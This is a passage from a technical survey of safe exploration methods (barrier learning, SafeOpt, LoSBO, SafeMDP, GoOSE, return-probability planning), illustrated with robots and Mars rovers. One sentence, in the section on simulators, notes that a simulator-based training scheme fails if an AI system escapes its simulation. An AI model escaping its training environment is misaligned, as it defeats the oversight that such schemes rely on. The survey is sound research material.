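The damage signal also has to be accurate. If a sensor misses half of all stains, the expected exposure doubles. False alarms are worse, because a sensor that reports one false stain in 10,000 trials will eventually make the robot rule out every fluid it has. The same happens if every action carries a tiny real risk. A damage budget does not solve this, since any constant risk will exhaust a finite budget over an unlimited run.

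The MDP theorem also assumes that the learner can sample any state-action pair at will. A physical robot has to travel to each state and continue from wherever its action takes it. On the ramp, it cannot observe that braking leads from the upper tile to the lower one without then falling off the end. Ruling out all five pairs therefore takes five falls instead of two. Castellano and colleagues proved their bound for free sampling and relied on experiments for longer episodes.

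Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, removed this assumption for agents that learn in episodes. Their agent always begins in the same state and has no known safe policy. An action is unsafe if its average cost exceeds a limit or if it can lead to a state with no safe action. Their algorithm works backwards from harm to rule out actions, much as the barrier learner does, but only once it is statistically confident that a cost is over the limit.

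The number of episodes containing an unsafe action depends on how hard each unsafe action is to identify. An action whose average cost exceeds the limit by Δ has a difficulty of 1/Δ². If an action is unsafe only because it can lead to a doomed state, its difficulty is the total for all actions in that state, divided by the probability of getting there. If it can lead to several doomed states, its difficulty is the lowest of these values. Suppose an action leads to a doomed state 5% of the time, and both actions there exceed the limit by 0.1. Each of those has a difficulty of 100, so the first action's difficulty is 200/0.05 = 4,000. Zuo and colleagues add up the difficulties of all unsafe actions in states that safe behaviour can reach. With high probability, the number of episodes with an unsafe action is at most this sum, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

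They also proved that some of this exposure is unavoidable. In a family of simple tree-shaped problems that can include this example, any method that rules out the unsafe action with 99% reliability has to take it at least 489 times on average, unless it makes further assumptions.

In the experiment, an agent crossed a grid of 25 tiles over 10,000 episodes of 20 steps each. The expected violation per episode fell from 0.383 in the first 500 episodes to 0.047 in the last 500. Each unsafe move exceeded the limit by 0.1 to 0.25, so the agent still made an unsafe move every two to five episodes in those last 500.

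The theorems for barrier learning also require finite sets of states and actions, and dividing a continuous space into cells produces a number of states that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to classify actions in a continuous state space, assuming that each action has a single certain outcome. The trained network may classify every action in every state as unsafe. This classification is self-consistent, because an action is unsafe if it leads to a state where every action is unsafe. The barrier learner avoids this problem by starting with every action marked as safe, while the network needs some data that the designer already knows to be safe. Castellano and colleagues proved that every other self-consistent classification identifies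 a region where the agent can stay safe forever, but they did not bound the number of failures during training.

### Failing only in a simulator

A simulator meets several of these assumptions. A simulated robot survives every fall, the program can report every collision, and the designer can start the robot in any state. However, a barrier that holds in the simulator may not hold in the real building.

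Zero tolerance makes this easier, because the barrier depends only on which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. The simulator's probabilities can be wrong as long as it includes every outcome that can occur. A designer could make the wheels slip on 10% of moves instead of 0.1%, so that the learner meets this danger 100 times sooner. Including dangers that don't exist makes the robot more cautious, possibly too cautious to be useful, but omitting a real one, such as a wet floor, can leave a fatal action marked as safe. Castellano and colleagues noted in 2020 that policies learned in simulators tend to perform poorly in practice, which leads designers to add random variations during training.

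*Online Learning 2*, a post describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, bounds the length of a training phase in which catastrophes are acceptable. The learner tries several policies in a simulator, or has human overseers judge its choices, and then picks one policy to deploy. If one input in a million is dangerous, the learner needs about a million ordinary inputs to see one. The designer therefore supplies a guess about which inputs are dangerous. If the guess puts 1% of its weight on the dangerous input, the learner needs only about 100 samples. The length of training then depends on the quality of the guess instead of on how small a risk the designer will tolerate.

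The guess must give some weight to every input that could be catastrophic for any of the policies, which the post acknowledges may be very difficult. The post also warns that the method fails if an AI system can escape its simulation, since its failures would then be real. With human review, the reviewer's ability to recognise harm limits the accuracy of the damage signal.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) first trains a policy for staying safe, then lets the agent explore with a target of zero mistakes. The remaining failures came mainly from incomplete coverage, in regions where the safety policy had too little training. Barrier learning is also vulnerable to gaps in coverage because it treats every action as safe until it has evidence of harm.

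## Growing a known safe set by assuming smoothness

Unlike the barrier learner, a learner that aims for no violations has to treat every action as unsafe until it can prove the action safe. It can sometimes do this without trying the action, if it starts from a safe seed (one or more actions already known to be safe) and safety changes smoothly from one action to the next.

Suppose a robot drives towards the top of a staircase at a speed it chooses and brakes at a fixed mark. Its safety margin is the distance between its stopping point and the edge, and a negative margin means a fall. The designer knows that 0.3 metres per second is a safe speed and that the margin changes by at most 2 metres for each metre per second of change in speed, so the Lipschitz constant L is 2. At 0.3 metres per second, the robot measures a margin of 0.5 metres. The margin cannot reach zero until the speed has changed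 by 0.5/2 = 0.25 metres per second, so every speed up to 0.55 metres per second is safe. If the measurement could be wrong by 0.1 metres, the robot has to assume a margin of 0.4 metres, which certifies speeds only up to 0.5 metres per second.

With exact measurements, the robot can next test 0.55, measure the margin there and certify higher speeds. If the margin actually falls by 1 metre for each extra metre per second of speed, the true limit is 0.8 metres per second. The robot tests 0.55, 0.675 and 0.7375, halving the remaining distance to the limit each time, and never crosses it.

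Setting L too high wastes time. If the designer sets it to 20, each test covers only 5% of the remaining distance, so the robot needs 14 tests to get halfway to the limit. If the designer instead sets L too low, at 0.5, the first measurement would seem to certify speeds up to 1.3, and the robot could fall down the stairs on its second run.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this argument into an algorithm, SafeOpt, that handles noisy measurements and also searches for the best action. Each action x has an unknown average value f(x) and is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. The set of actions is finite, and no action affects the outcomes of later ones.

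SafeOpt estimates f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. After some measurements, the process gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every action, including untested ones. The standard deviation is small near tested actions and larger further away. A formula called the kernel determines how closely the values of two actions are related. At each step, SafeOpt does the following:

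1. It computes a confidence interval for every action, μ(x) ± √β σ(x), where β controls how cautious the algorithm is. It keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals for that action. Call the ends of this part ℓ(x) and u(x).
2. It adds an action x′ to the safe set if some safe action x satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the two actions.
3. It lists the expanders. These are safe actions that could certify a new action if their true value were as high as u(x).
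4. It lists the potential maximisers, which are safe actions whose u(x) is at least as high as the best ℓ in the safe set.
5. It tries the expander or potential maximiser with the widest interval.

For instance, if the interval for the margin at 0.3 metres per second runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the robot can certify speeds up to 0.5 metres per second. If the true margin were 0.6, it could certify speeds up to 0.6 metres per second, so 0.3 is an expander and may be worth measuring again. Sui and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that always picks the safe action with the highest u(x). It sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it never tested unrewarding actions at the edge of the safe set.

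Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The seed contains at least one action, and every action in it is safe.
- The designer knows a Lipschitz constant L for f.
- The noise averages zero and never exceeds a known size.
- The designer knows an upper limit on the norm of f. This norm comes from the kernel (its full name is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm) and measures how large and how wiggly a function is.

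The theorem needs the norm because f is one fixed function, and a sufficiently wiggly function would fall outside intervals designed for typical smooth ones. With a suitable β, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that SafeOpt never takes an action with a value below h and also identifies, after a finite number of steps, an action whose value is within ε of the best it could reach. The required number of steps grows with the number of reachable actions, and halving ε at least quadruples it.

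The proof of safety is short. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true value lies inside its interval at every step. If x is safe and certifies x′, then

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The rest of the proof shows that SafeOpt keeps making progress. While the safe set stays the same, the intervals of the expanders and potential maximisers narrow. Once every expander's interval is narrower than ε, either the next measurement enlarges the safe set or the set already contains everything the learner can reach at that accuracy. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) uses the same argument for several safety constraints at once.

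The guarantee applies to the average value f(x), not to each outcome. A speed that leaves an average margin of 5 centimetres counts as safe even if wheel slip moves the stopping point by 10 centimetres from run to run. Where a single bad outcome is irreversible, the designer has to set h high enough to allow for this variation.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions that matched its assumptions, on film ratings, and on recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries. In the rat data, each action was one of 126 electrode configurations, and an action counted as unsafe if it produced a weak response. SafeOpt rarely chose an unsafe action in any of these tests, while a standard optimiser with no safety rule soon chose one.

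### Why the learner cannot cross an unsafe gap

SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the best reachable action, which may be much worse than the best safe action. Sui and colleagues define reachability by imagining a learner that can measure every action in its safe set to within ε. The learner adds each action x′ for which some safe x satisfies f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, then measures the new actions and repeats. The reachable set is everything it has added when the process stops.

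Suppose the robot's wheels wobble at speeds between 0.8 and 1.0, making it overshoot the edge, but run smoothly again above 1.0. To certify 1.1 from 0.7, the robot would need a margin of at least 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 metres at 0.7. But the margin is zero at 0.8, so at 0.7 it can be at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres. In general, the margin at any safe point is at most L times the distance to the nearest unsafe point, so the certified region around it always stops before the gap. More measurements don't help, because this limit holds even if the robot knows the margin exactly.

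With two or more settings to adjust, the learner may be able to go around an unsafe region, but only if the margin is large enough along the whole route. If the actions lie on a grid with a spacing of 0.1 and L is 2, the learner needs a margin of 0.2 to certify the next grid point. A coarse grid can therefore prevent the learner from expanding beyond its seed. Grids also become impractical as the number of dimensions grows.

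SafeOpt also explores parts of the boundary that may not matter for finding the best action. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) let an optimiser with no safety rule propose actions. If their algorithm, GoOSE, cannot yet certify a proposal as safe, it takes safe measurements relevant to that proposal until it can either certify the action or remove it from the optimiser's options. In their experiments, this took far fewer measurements than exploring the whole boundary. GoOSE also covers deterministic environments with states, where the agent must be able to return after each step.

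### Optimistic and pessimistic action sets

GoOSE keeps one set of actions that are certainly safe and another of actions that might be safe. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) uses the same idea to prove regret bounds. In its setting, the loss from each action can change from round to round, even adversarially. The reference policy is the best single action that is safe in every round. An action a is safe if f*(a) ≤ 0, where f* is an unknown function from a known class. The learner receives noisy measurements of f* for the actions it takes.

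After each round, the learner discards the candidate rules that fit its measurements too poorly. The optimistic set contains every action that is safe under at least one remaining rule, and the pessimistic set contains every action that is safe under all of them. A standard online learning method recommends an action from the optimistic set, and the learner then replaces it with one from the pessimistic set. With high probability, every action the learner takes is therefore safe.

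The regret depends on the eluder dimension, which measures how many informative actions there can be before the learner has little left to learn about the rule. An action is independent of earlier actions, at scale ε, if two candidate rules can differ by more than ε on it while the square root of their summed squared differences on the earlier actions is at most ε. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each is independent of those before it, at some scale larger than ε. It is at most N − 1 for N candidate rules, and it grows only as d·log(1/ε) for linear rules with d unknown weights.

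For a linear constraint, suppose an action is a list of d motor commands and is safe if a weighted sum of them, f*·a, is at most b. The robot doesn't know the weights, but the designer promises that every action of length b or less is safe. This promise implies that the list of weights has length at most 1. When the learning method recommends an action ã that is not certainly safe, the algorithm shrinks it towards zero until it is. The cost of shrinking has a limit:

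1. The action ã is in the optimistic set, so some candidate rule f gives f·ã ≤ b.
2. The algorithm multiplies ã by the largest γ below 1 that makes it safe under every candidate. At that point some other candidate f′ puts it exactly at the limit, so f′·(γã) = b.
3. The first candidate gives f·(γã) ≤ γb, so the two disagree about the chosen action by at least (1 − γ)b.
4. Shrinking moves the action by at most (1 − γ)D, where D is the length of the longest action. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, the extra loss is at most (1 − γ)KD.

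The extra loss is therefore at most KD/b for each unit of disagreement between the candidates. The learner pays for caution only when the action it takes is also informative. The eluder dimension limits the total disagreement over the run, and Sridharan and Yoo obtain, for linear losses, a regret of at most the order of

(d/b)·√T·log(T/(dδ)).

The best earlier bound identified in the paper for this setting grew as T^(2/3), while the new bound grows as √T. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, ignoring the other factors in the bounds. Halving b, which halves the radius of the seed, doubles the new bound.

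If the designer only wants the total violation to grow more slowly than T, the learner can take the recommended action from the optimistic set without the shrinking step, and its regret bound no longer depends on b. So the size of the seed matters specifically for avoiding every violation.

### When the safe set cannot grow

As b approaches zero, the bound becomes infinite. Sridharan and Yoo show how learning fails when the seed contains only the zero action and an action a is safe if f*·a ≤ 0. A robot that sends no command to its motors measures f*·0 = 0 whatever the weights in f* are, so it learns nothing about them. Every nonzero command is unsafe under some candidate rule, so the robot has to stand still forever, even though at least half of all possible directions are safe. If the best safe command would earn one point per step, the robot's regret after 1,000 steps is 1,000.

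The eluder dimension in this example is still only about d·log(1/ε), so there is little to learn, but the robot cannot learn any of it from inside the seed. The weights have length at most 1, so f*·a is 1-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. A margin of b at the zero action therefore certifies every action within a distance of b, so b must be positive for this argument to certify any other action.

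The general result concerns any safe set that contains the seed and meets two conditions: knowing f* exactly on the set would not prove any outside action safe, and every action in the set is worse than the best safe action by at least c. Any learner that must satisfy the constraint in every round then has regret of at least cT. The proof gives the learner the set and the exact value of f* on each action in it. The learner still cannot prove any other action safe, so it must choose from the set and loses at least c per round.

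If the best speed is above 1.0, the robot with the wobbling wheels has regret relative to that speed that grows linearly. SafeOpt's guarantee avoids this problem by comparing the learner only with the best reachable speed.

Sridharan and Yoo also proved a partial converse for problems with a fixed loss and a finite eluder dimension. If every way of replacing optimistic actions with pessimistic ones keeps adding more loss than the information gained can offset, then such a trapping set exists and no safe learner achieves sublinear regret. The result is asymptotic, so it gives no estimate for a run of a particular length.

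The safe set can also grow without smoothness if there are finitely many actions and any two candidate rules differ by at least Δ on some action in the seed. The learner can then identify the true rule without leaving the seed, with a regret bound proportional to 1/Δ. For example, a robot could drive very slowly, learn from its wheels' grip which of two floor coatings it is on, and then know its safe speed.

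### What happens when the constants are guesses

Designers often use methods like SafeOpt to tune machines. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that used Bayesian optimization, the family of methods that includes SafeOpt, to tune physical hardware. Only some of these methods aim to avoid unsafe settings, and those depend on constants the designer must supply.

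Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of had replaced the theoretical width of the confidence intervals with a guess. Most multiplied the standard deviation by a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. The original formula gives intervals too wide to use. At step 10 with δ = 1%, its multiplier is above 300 even when the kernel's complexity term is only 1. Newer formulas give much tighter intervals, but their multiplier is still the norm of f plus an allowance for noise, so it is at least 10 for a function with a norm of 10.

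They tested the consequences on 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10, running each algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 steps per run. The versions that used a norm bound set δ to 1%. Performance is the value of the action the algorithm recommends at the end, measured from the safety threshold, as a share of the best possible.

| Safety rule | Runs with a violation (average) | Runs with a violation (worst function) | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
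|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound of 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound of 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound of 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (Lipschitz and noise bounds only) | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With the norm bound too low, the failure rate on the worst function was 13 times the theorem's 1% limit for each function (δ = 1%). The average failure rate was 0.859%, but a designer has only one function to deal with, so an average below 1% is not enough. A large norm bound is safer but often leaves the algorithm stuck at its starting point.

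The designer cannot tune the multiplier by trial and error either, because the errors would be the violations the algorithm is supposed to prevent. Fiedler and colleagues accept that this matters less where a crash does no lasting damage, and recommend other methods for such cases. They also argue that engineers currently cannot reliably derive a norm bound from what they know about a machine.

Their remedy is Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), which goes back to the simple argument about the robot's speed. If a measurement y of action x is wrong by at most E, LoSBO certifies x′ when

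y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe action to try next, but not to determine which actions are safe. The designer can therefore adjust the multiplier without affecting safety. If L and E are correct, LoSBO never takes an unsafe action, with no probability of failure. Assuming a Lipschitz constant is also weaker than assuming a norm bound. Turchetta and colleagues note that a norm bound serves as a Lipschitz constant when the kernel defines the distance, whereas a Lipschitz constant does not by itself limit the norm.

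LoSBO is not guaranteed to find the best reachable action, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases. In the experiments, they computed L from the true function and added 10%, which is impossible when the function is unknown. The results therefore show how well LoSBO works with a good L, but not how hard it is to find one. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge whether the result is reliable.

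### Estimating the constants from data

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, replied that the Lipschitz constant and the noise bound are usually unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm. No finite set of measurements can determine either one. If the robot measures a margin of 0.5 metres at speeds of 0.3 and 0.5, the margin may be constant between them, or it may dip below zero at 0.4, which would require an L above 5. Measuring at more speeds would narrow the possibilities, but the robot must already know that those speeds are safe.

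Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm as the learner collects data. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements, computes the norm of each, and uses one of the largest as its bound. It repeats this at every step and never lowers the bound. The proof assumes that the true function's norm is another random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions.

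In a test on 200 artificial functions, the algorithm underestimated the norm twice. It also tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials without a violation. The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. With the settings used in the experiments, the probability of a run without a violation is at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, which leaves a chance of up to about 11% that a violation occurs. This bound holds only with 99% confidence, because the random functions may be unrepresentative.

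The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested actions. A machine's behaviour often changes most abruptly where it becomes unstable. A disturbance multiplied by 0.9999 at each step dies out, but one multiplied by 1.0001 eventually becomes enormous. A single norm for the whole space has to allow for such places, even if the learner never visits them. Local norms let the learner explore faster where the function is smoother. However, the safe set grows towards its boundary, where the function may be rougher than the data from inside suggest.

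Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, gave norm estimation a firmer mathematical basis. The smallest-norm function that passes exactly through a set of measured points never has a larger norm than the true function, and its norm rises towards the true value as the points get denser. Wenzel and colleagues proved that, for certain kernels and sufficiently smooth functions, the gap between the two norms shrinks as a power of the spacing between points. Their method fits this power law to the norms from several spacings and extrapolates to zero spacing.

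The method needs noise-free measurements from the whole space, and taking them must be safe. These conditions are realistic when the function is a computer program, such as a slow controller that an engineer wants to replace with a faster approximation. A robot at the top of the stairs cannot use the method, because it would first have to test the speeds that might make it fall. The method also does not cover the Gaussian kernel, one of the most common kernels.

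Some recent algorithms relax the other assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles different kinds of noise, but its rule for finding expanders still uses the norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) needs neither a norm bound nor a Lipschitz constant. Instead, the designer supplies a random model of the unknown function, whose samples may include sudden jumps. The algorithm draws many functions from this model, adjusts them to fit the data, and takes their lowest and highest values at each setting as its bounds.

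With 100 possible settings, one reward function and one safety constraint, the basic theorem requires about 4,500 sampled functions to give 99% confidence that the bounds fail at most 10% of the time. The algorithm tuned a real pendulum over 20 trials without a violation. Its guarantee assumes that the true function comes from the same distribution as the samples. If the designer's model omits the speeds at which the wheels wobble, the bounds may not account for them.

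## Exploring only where the agent can get back

SafeOpt can try any action after any other, because no action affects what it can do next. But a rover has to drive to each place it measures, and every move changes which moves it can make next. If it can descend steep slopes but not climb them, it could drive into a steep-sided crater with a flat, firm floor and be unharmed there, but never get out. Before entering a state, the rover must therefore establish that the state is safe and that a safe route leads out.

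### A required chance of getting home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. The agent doesn't know how its environment works, but it has a belief, a probability distribution over possible MDPs. At a random moment, the recall time, exploration ends and the agent has to go home. An exploration policy is safe at level p if some return policy then gets the agent home with probability at least p, averaged over the belief, the recall time and the outcomes of the actions. For example, a rover meets a level of 0.98 if it always gets home in environments that make up 98% of the belief's probability, even if it never gets home in the rest.

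The agent has to use the same return policy in every environment in its belief. Suppose a valley has two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the rover doesn't know which is which. A way home certainly exists, but the rover has only a 50% chance of taking it.

Averaging the environments and planning in the average one is also a mistake. If a slope has a 50% chance of being climbable, the rover's true chance of getting out is 50%, because a slope that stops it once will stop it every time. In the average environment, however, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a rover that keeps trying is sure to get out eventually.

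Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a map. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and a solution has to satisfy all of them. On the map, the way home passes through one stage per clause. Each stage has three gates, one for each condition in the clause, and a gate is open only if its condition holds. If the rover considers every combination of true and false values equally likely, it has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

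Their algorithm therefore imposes a stricter condition that is easier to check. It still plans in the average environment, but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain transition. For a slope that is climbable with probability q, the penalty is 2q(1 − q) per attempt. Climbing the slope in the average environment takes an expected 1/q attempts, so the total penalty is 2(1 − q). With q at 0.8, the algorithm estimates the rover's chance of getting out at 60%, when the true chance is 80%. The error is always on the safe side, but it doubles the estimated risk.

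The algorithm first computes the best policy for returning under these penalties. It then finds the policy that explores most while keeping the estimated chance of return at least p. After each move, it updates the belief and plans again.

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using elevation data from orbit. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. They measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

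| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned in the average environment without penalties did equally badly, even with a required safety level of 0.98.

The guarantee is weaker than the levels suggest. Each time the algorithm plans, it resets home to the rover's current position, so the rover keeps a probable route back to that position, not to its landing site. If each of 100 successive moves carried a 2% risk of leaving no way back, the rover would have only a 13% chance of avoiding that outcome throughout. The guarantee also depends on the belief being accurate.

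### Safe, reachable and returnable states

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, simplified the problem by assuming that the agent knows exactly where every action leads, but not which states are safe. Each state s has an unknown safety value, and the state is safe if that value is at least h. The safety value is Lipschitz continuous across states, with a known constant L. The agent can measure it only in states it visits, and the measurements are noisy. As in SafeOpt, a Gaussian process gives each state's safety value a confidence interval from ℓ(s) to u(s).

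The algorithm, SafeMDP, keeps a set of states that the agent may enter. At the start this is the safe seed, and the agent must be able to travel between any two states in the seed without leaving it. A single state where the agent can stay put is enough. After each measurement, SafeMDP does the following:

1. It certifies states as safe from the lower limits ℓ of the permitted states, by the same Lipschitz rule as SafeOpt.
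2. It picks out the certified states that the agent can reach in one move from the permitted set.
3. It adds those from which a path through certified states, however long, leads back to the permitted set.
4. It selects the permitted states where a high measurement could certify something new, and sends the agent to the most uncertain of them by the shortest safe path.

Suppose a rover explores six tiles, three on a plateau and three on a crater floor.

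| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A | B | C |
| Crater floor | D | E | F |

The rover can drive both ways along each row. It can drop from A to D or from B to E but cannot climb back. A ramp between C and F works in both directions. The rover has a map of these routes, but the map doesn't show how firm the soil is. Firmness has to be at least 0 and changes by at most 1 from a tile to its neighbour. For simplicity, the measurements are exact.

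The rover starts on A and measures a firmness of 2. This certifies every tile within two steps, which is all the tiles except F. The rover could move to B or D. It can return from B, but the only way out of D runs through E and F and up the ramp, and F is not certified. The permitted set is therefore A and B, although D is certainly firm enough.

The rover measures a firmness of 1.5 at B. Certifying F, which is two steps away, would require a firmness of 2. C joins the permitted set because it is one move from B and the rover can drive back. E stays out of the set because the way out of E also runs through F.

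The rover measures 1.2 on C, which certifies F. The whole route from D through E and F to C is now known to be safe, so all three crater tiles join the permitted set. D is permitted because the rover now has a way out, not because it has learned anything new about the soil there. If C had measured 0.5, the rover could never have certified F and would have had to stay out of the crater permanently, even if the ramp was safe.

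Turchetta and colleagues made two changes to this procedure in GoOSE, their 2019 algorithm. SafeMDP extends the permitted set by one move per measurement, whereas GoOSE repeats the first three steps until the set stops growing. In the example, the measurement on A then permits both B and C, so the rover can drive to C without taking a measurement on B.

GoOSE also applies the return condition to both its pessimistic set, computed from the lower limits ℓ, and its optimistic set, computed from the upper limits u minus a tolerance ε. Suppose a planner proposes D as a destination when D is only in the optimistic set. GoOSE then sends the rover to measure C. A reading of 1.2 adds D to the pessimistic set, so the rover can go there, while a reading of 0.5 removes D from the optimistic set, so the planner has to propose another destination. In 64 simulated Mars scenarios, GoOSE typically needed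 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path to the goal.

### Why the number of measurements is finite

Both algorithms stop measuring a state once its confidence interval is narrower than ε. Each measurement in a state with a wider interval yields at least a certain amount of information about the safety function, and a smooth function contains only so much. The information capacity γₙ is the most that n measurements can reveal. If wᵢ is the width of the interval at the ith measurement, then

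nε² ≤ Σ wᵢ² ≤ Cβₙγₙ,

where βₙ sets the width of the intervals and C depends only on the noise. For common kernels, βₙγₙ grows more slowly than n, so the inequality eventually fails and the measurements must have stopped before then.

This is the simplest form of the argument, from *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024). The bounds for SafeMDP and GoOSE contain an extra factor, the number of states the agent can safely reach, because their proofs allow for a new round of measurements each time that set grows. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 (which makes C about 1.73), ε is 0.1 and βₙγₙ is 50, the simple bound is about 8,700 measurements. With 100 reachable states, the older bounds would be about 870,000. All of these bounds count measurements rather than moves, and the drive between two measurements can be long.

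The SafeMDP theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and finds every state it can safely reach at accuracy ε. Turchetta and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a crater in one corner. They treated the ground as flat and any attempt to climb more than 25 degrees as unsafe. The safety function was unknown because the rover wasn't given the terrain heights. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and stayed out of the crater. The rover soon got stuck when they removed the return condition, and it tried an unsafe slope when they removed only the safety condition.

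The test does not confirm the theorem, because the intervals were narrower than the theorem requires. They were meant to ensure safety at each iteration separately, not over the whole run. The rover could actually climb 30-degree slopes, so it also had a margin for error.

### Three assumptions about recovery

UCRL2 assumes that the whole environment is recoverable, so a single crater with no way out violates this assumption. However, the agent doesn't need to know the dynamics beforehand.

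SafeMDP and GoOSE assume that the agent starts in a region the designer knows to be recoverable, though the rest of the environment can be full of traps. Both algorithms need to know where each action leads (the dynamics) to find a way back. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to actions with random results, such as driving a rover that may skid on sand, but the agent still has to know the probability of each result.

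A different assumption is that the agent can infer from data which states are recoverable. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover does this by measuring heights from a distance, so it can learn about a slope before descending it. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, estimate how likely each way of controlling a system is to end in a region from which an operator can reset it. They give the example of a batch chemical reactor, which an operator can often reset only in the early phases, before irreversible reactions occur. Their method doesn't require known dynamics, but it requires smoothness, limits on the norms of the safety and reset functions, and at least one control that is known to be safe and to end in the reset region. The agent therefore has to start with a known recoverable region, which it then extends.

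Some methods try to learn which changes are reversible from the order in which states occur. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) points out that a classifier trained this way cannot tell a parked rover from a trapped one, because both produce a sequence of identical states, which looks the same forwards and backwards.

### Nonlinear systems with unknown dynamics

A moving vehicle cannot stop at once, so whether a position is safe depends on the vehicle's speed, and its state has to include both. Prajapat and colleagues' 2024 method handles such systems when the dynamics are known and only the safety constraint is unknown. It requires every plan to end in a terminal safe set, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe forever. For a car, this could be the set of states in which it is stationary in a safe place.

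The method cannot explore everything in every system. Suppose a pendulum can turn in only one direction and an obstacle lies somewhere ahead. By the time the pendulum is close enough to detect the obstacle, it can no longer turn back. The theorem on full exploration excludes systems like this.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for known dynamics. The agent learns in a single run without resets. It keeps a set of all the dynamics compatible with its data, and accepts a plan only if it obeys the constraints and ends in the safe set under every one of them. Among these plans, the agent looks for one that would lead somewhere informative under at least one of the candidate dynamics.

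The agent may miss its target because it doesn't know the true dynamics, but every plan yields information. If the agent arrives, it collects the data it came for. If it ends up far from the predicted path, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the agent has just taken measurements there. The counting argument above limits the number of plans. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never violates a constraint and finishes exploring in finite time.

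The result depends on these assumptions:

- The designer knows an upper limit on the norm of each component of the dynamics.
- The noise never exceeds a known size.
- The dynamics, the policies and the model's uncertainty are all Lipschitz.
- The information capacity grows slowly enough, as it does for common kernels.
- The agent starts in a known safe set. Under every candidate for the dynamics, a known controller can keep it there, and it can steer between any two states in the set within a fixed time.

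The norm limit is the same quantity that Fiedler and colleagues found engineers unable to derive reliably for SafeOpt. The Lipschitz constant matters too, because errors in the model compound over a plan. If each step adds an error of e, the predicted and actual paths can differ after H steps by

e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

With an error of 1 millimetre per step and a plan of 20 steps, this is 5.7 centimetres if L is 1.1, but 6.6 metres if L is 1.5. Noise adds to the error at every step and does not shrink with more data, so it also limits how close to a constraint the agent can safely learn to operate.

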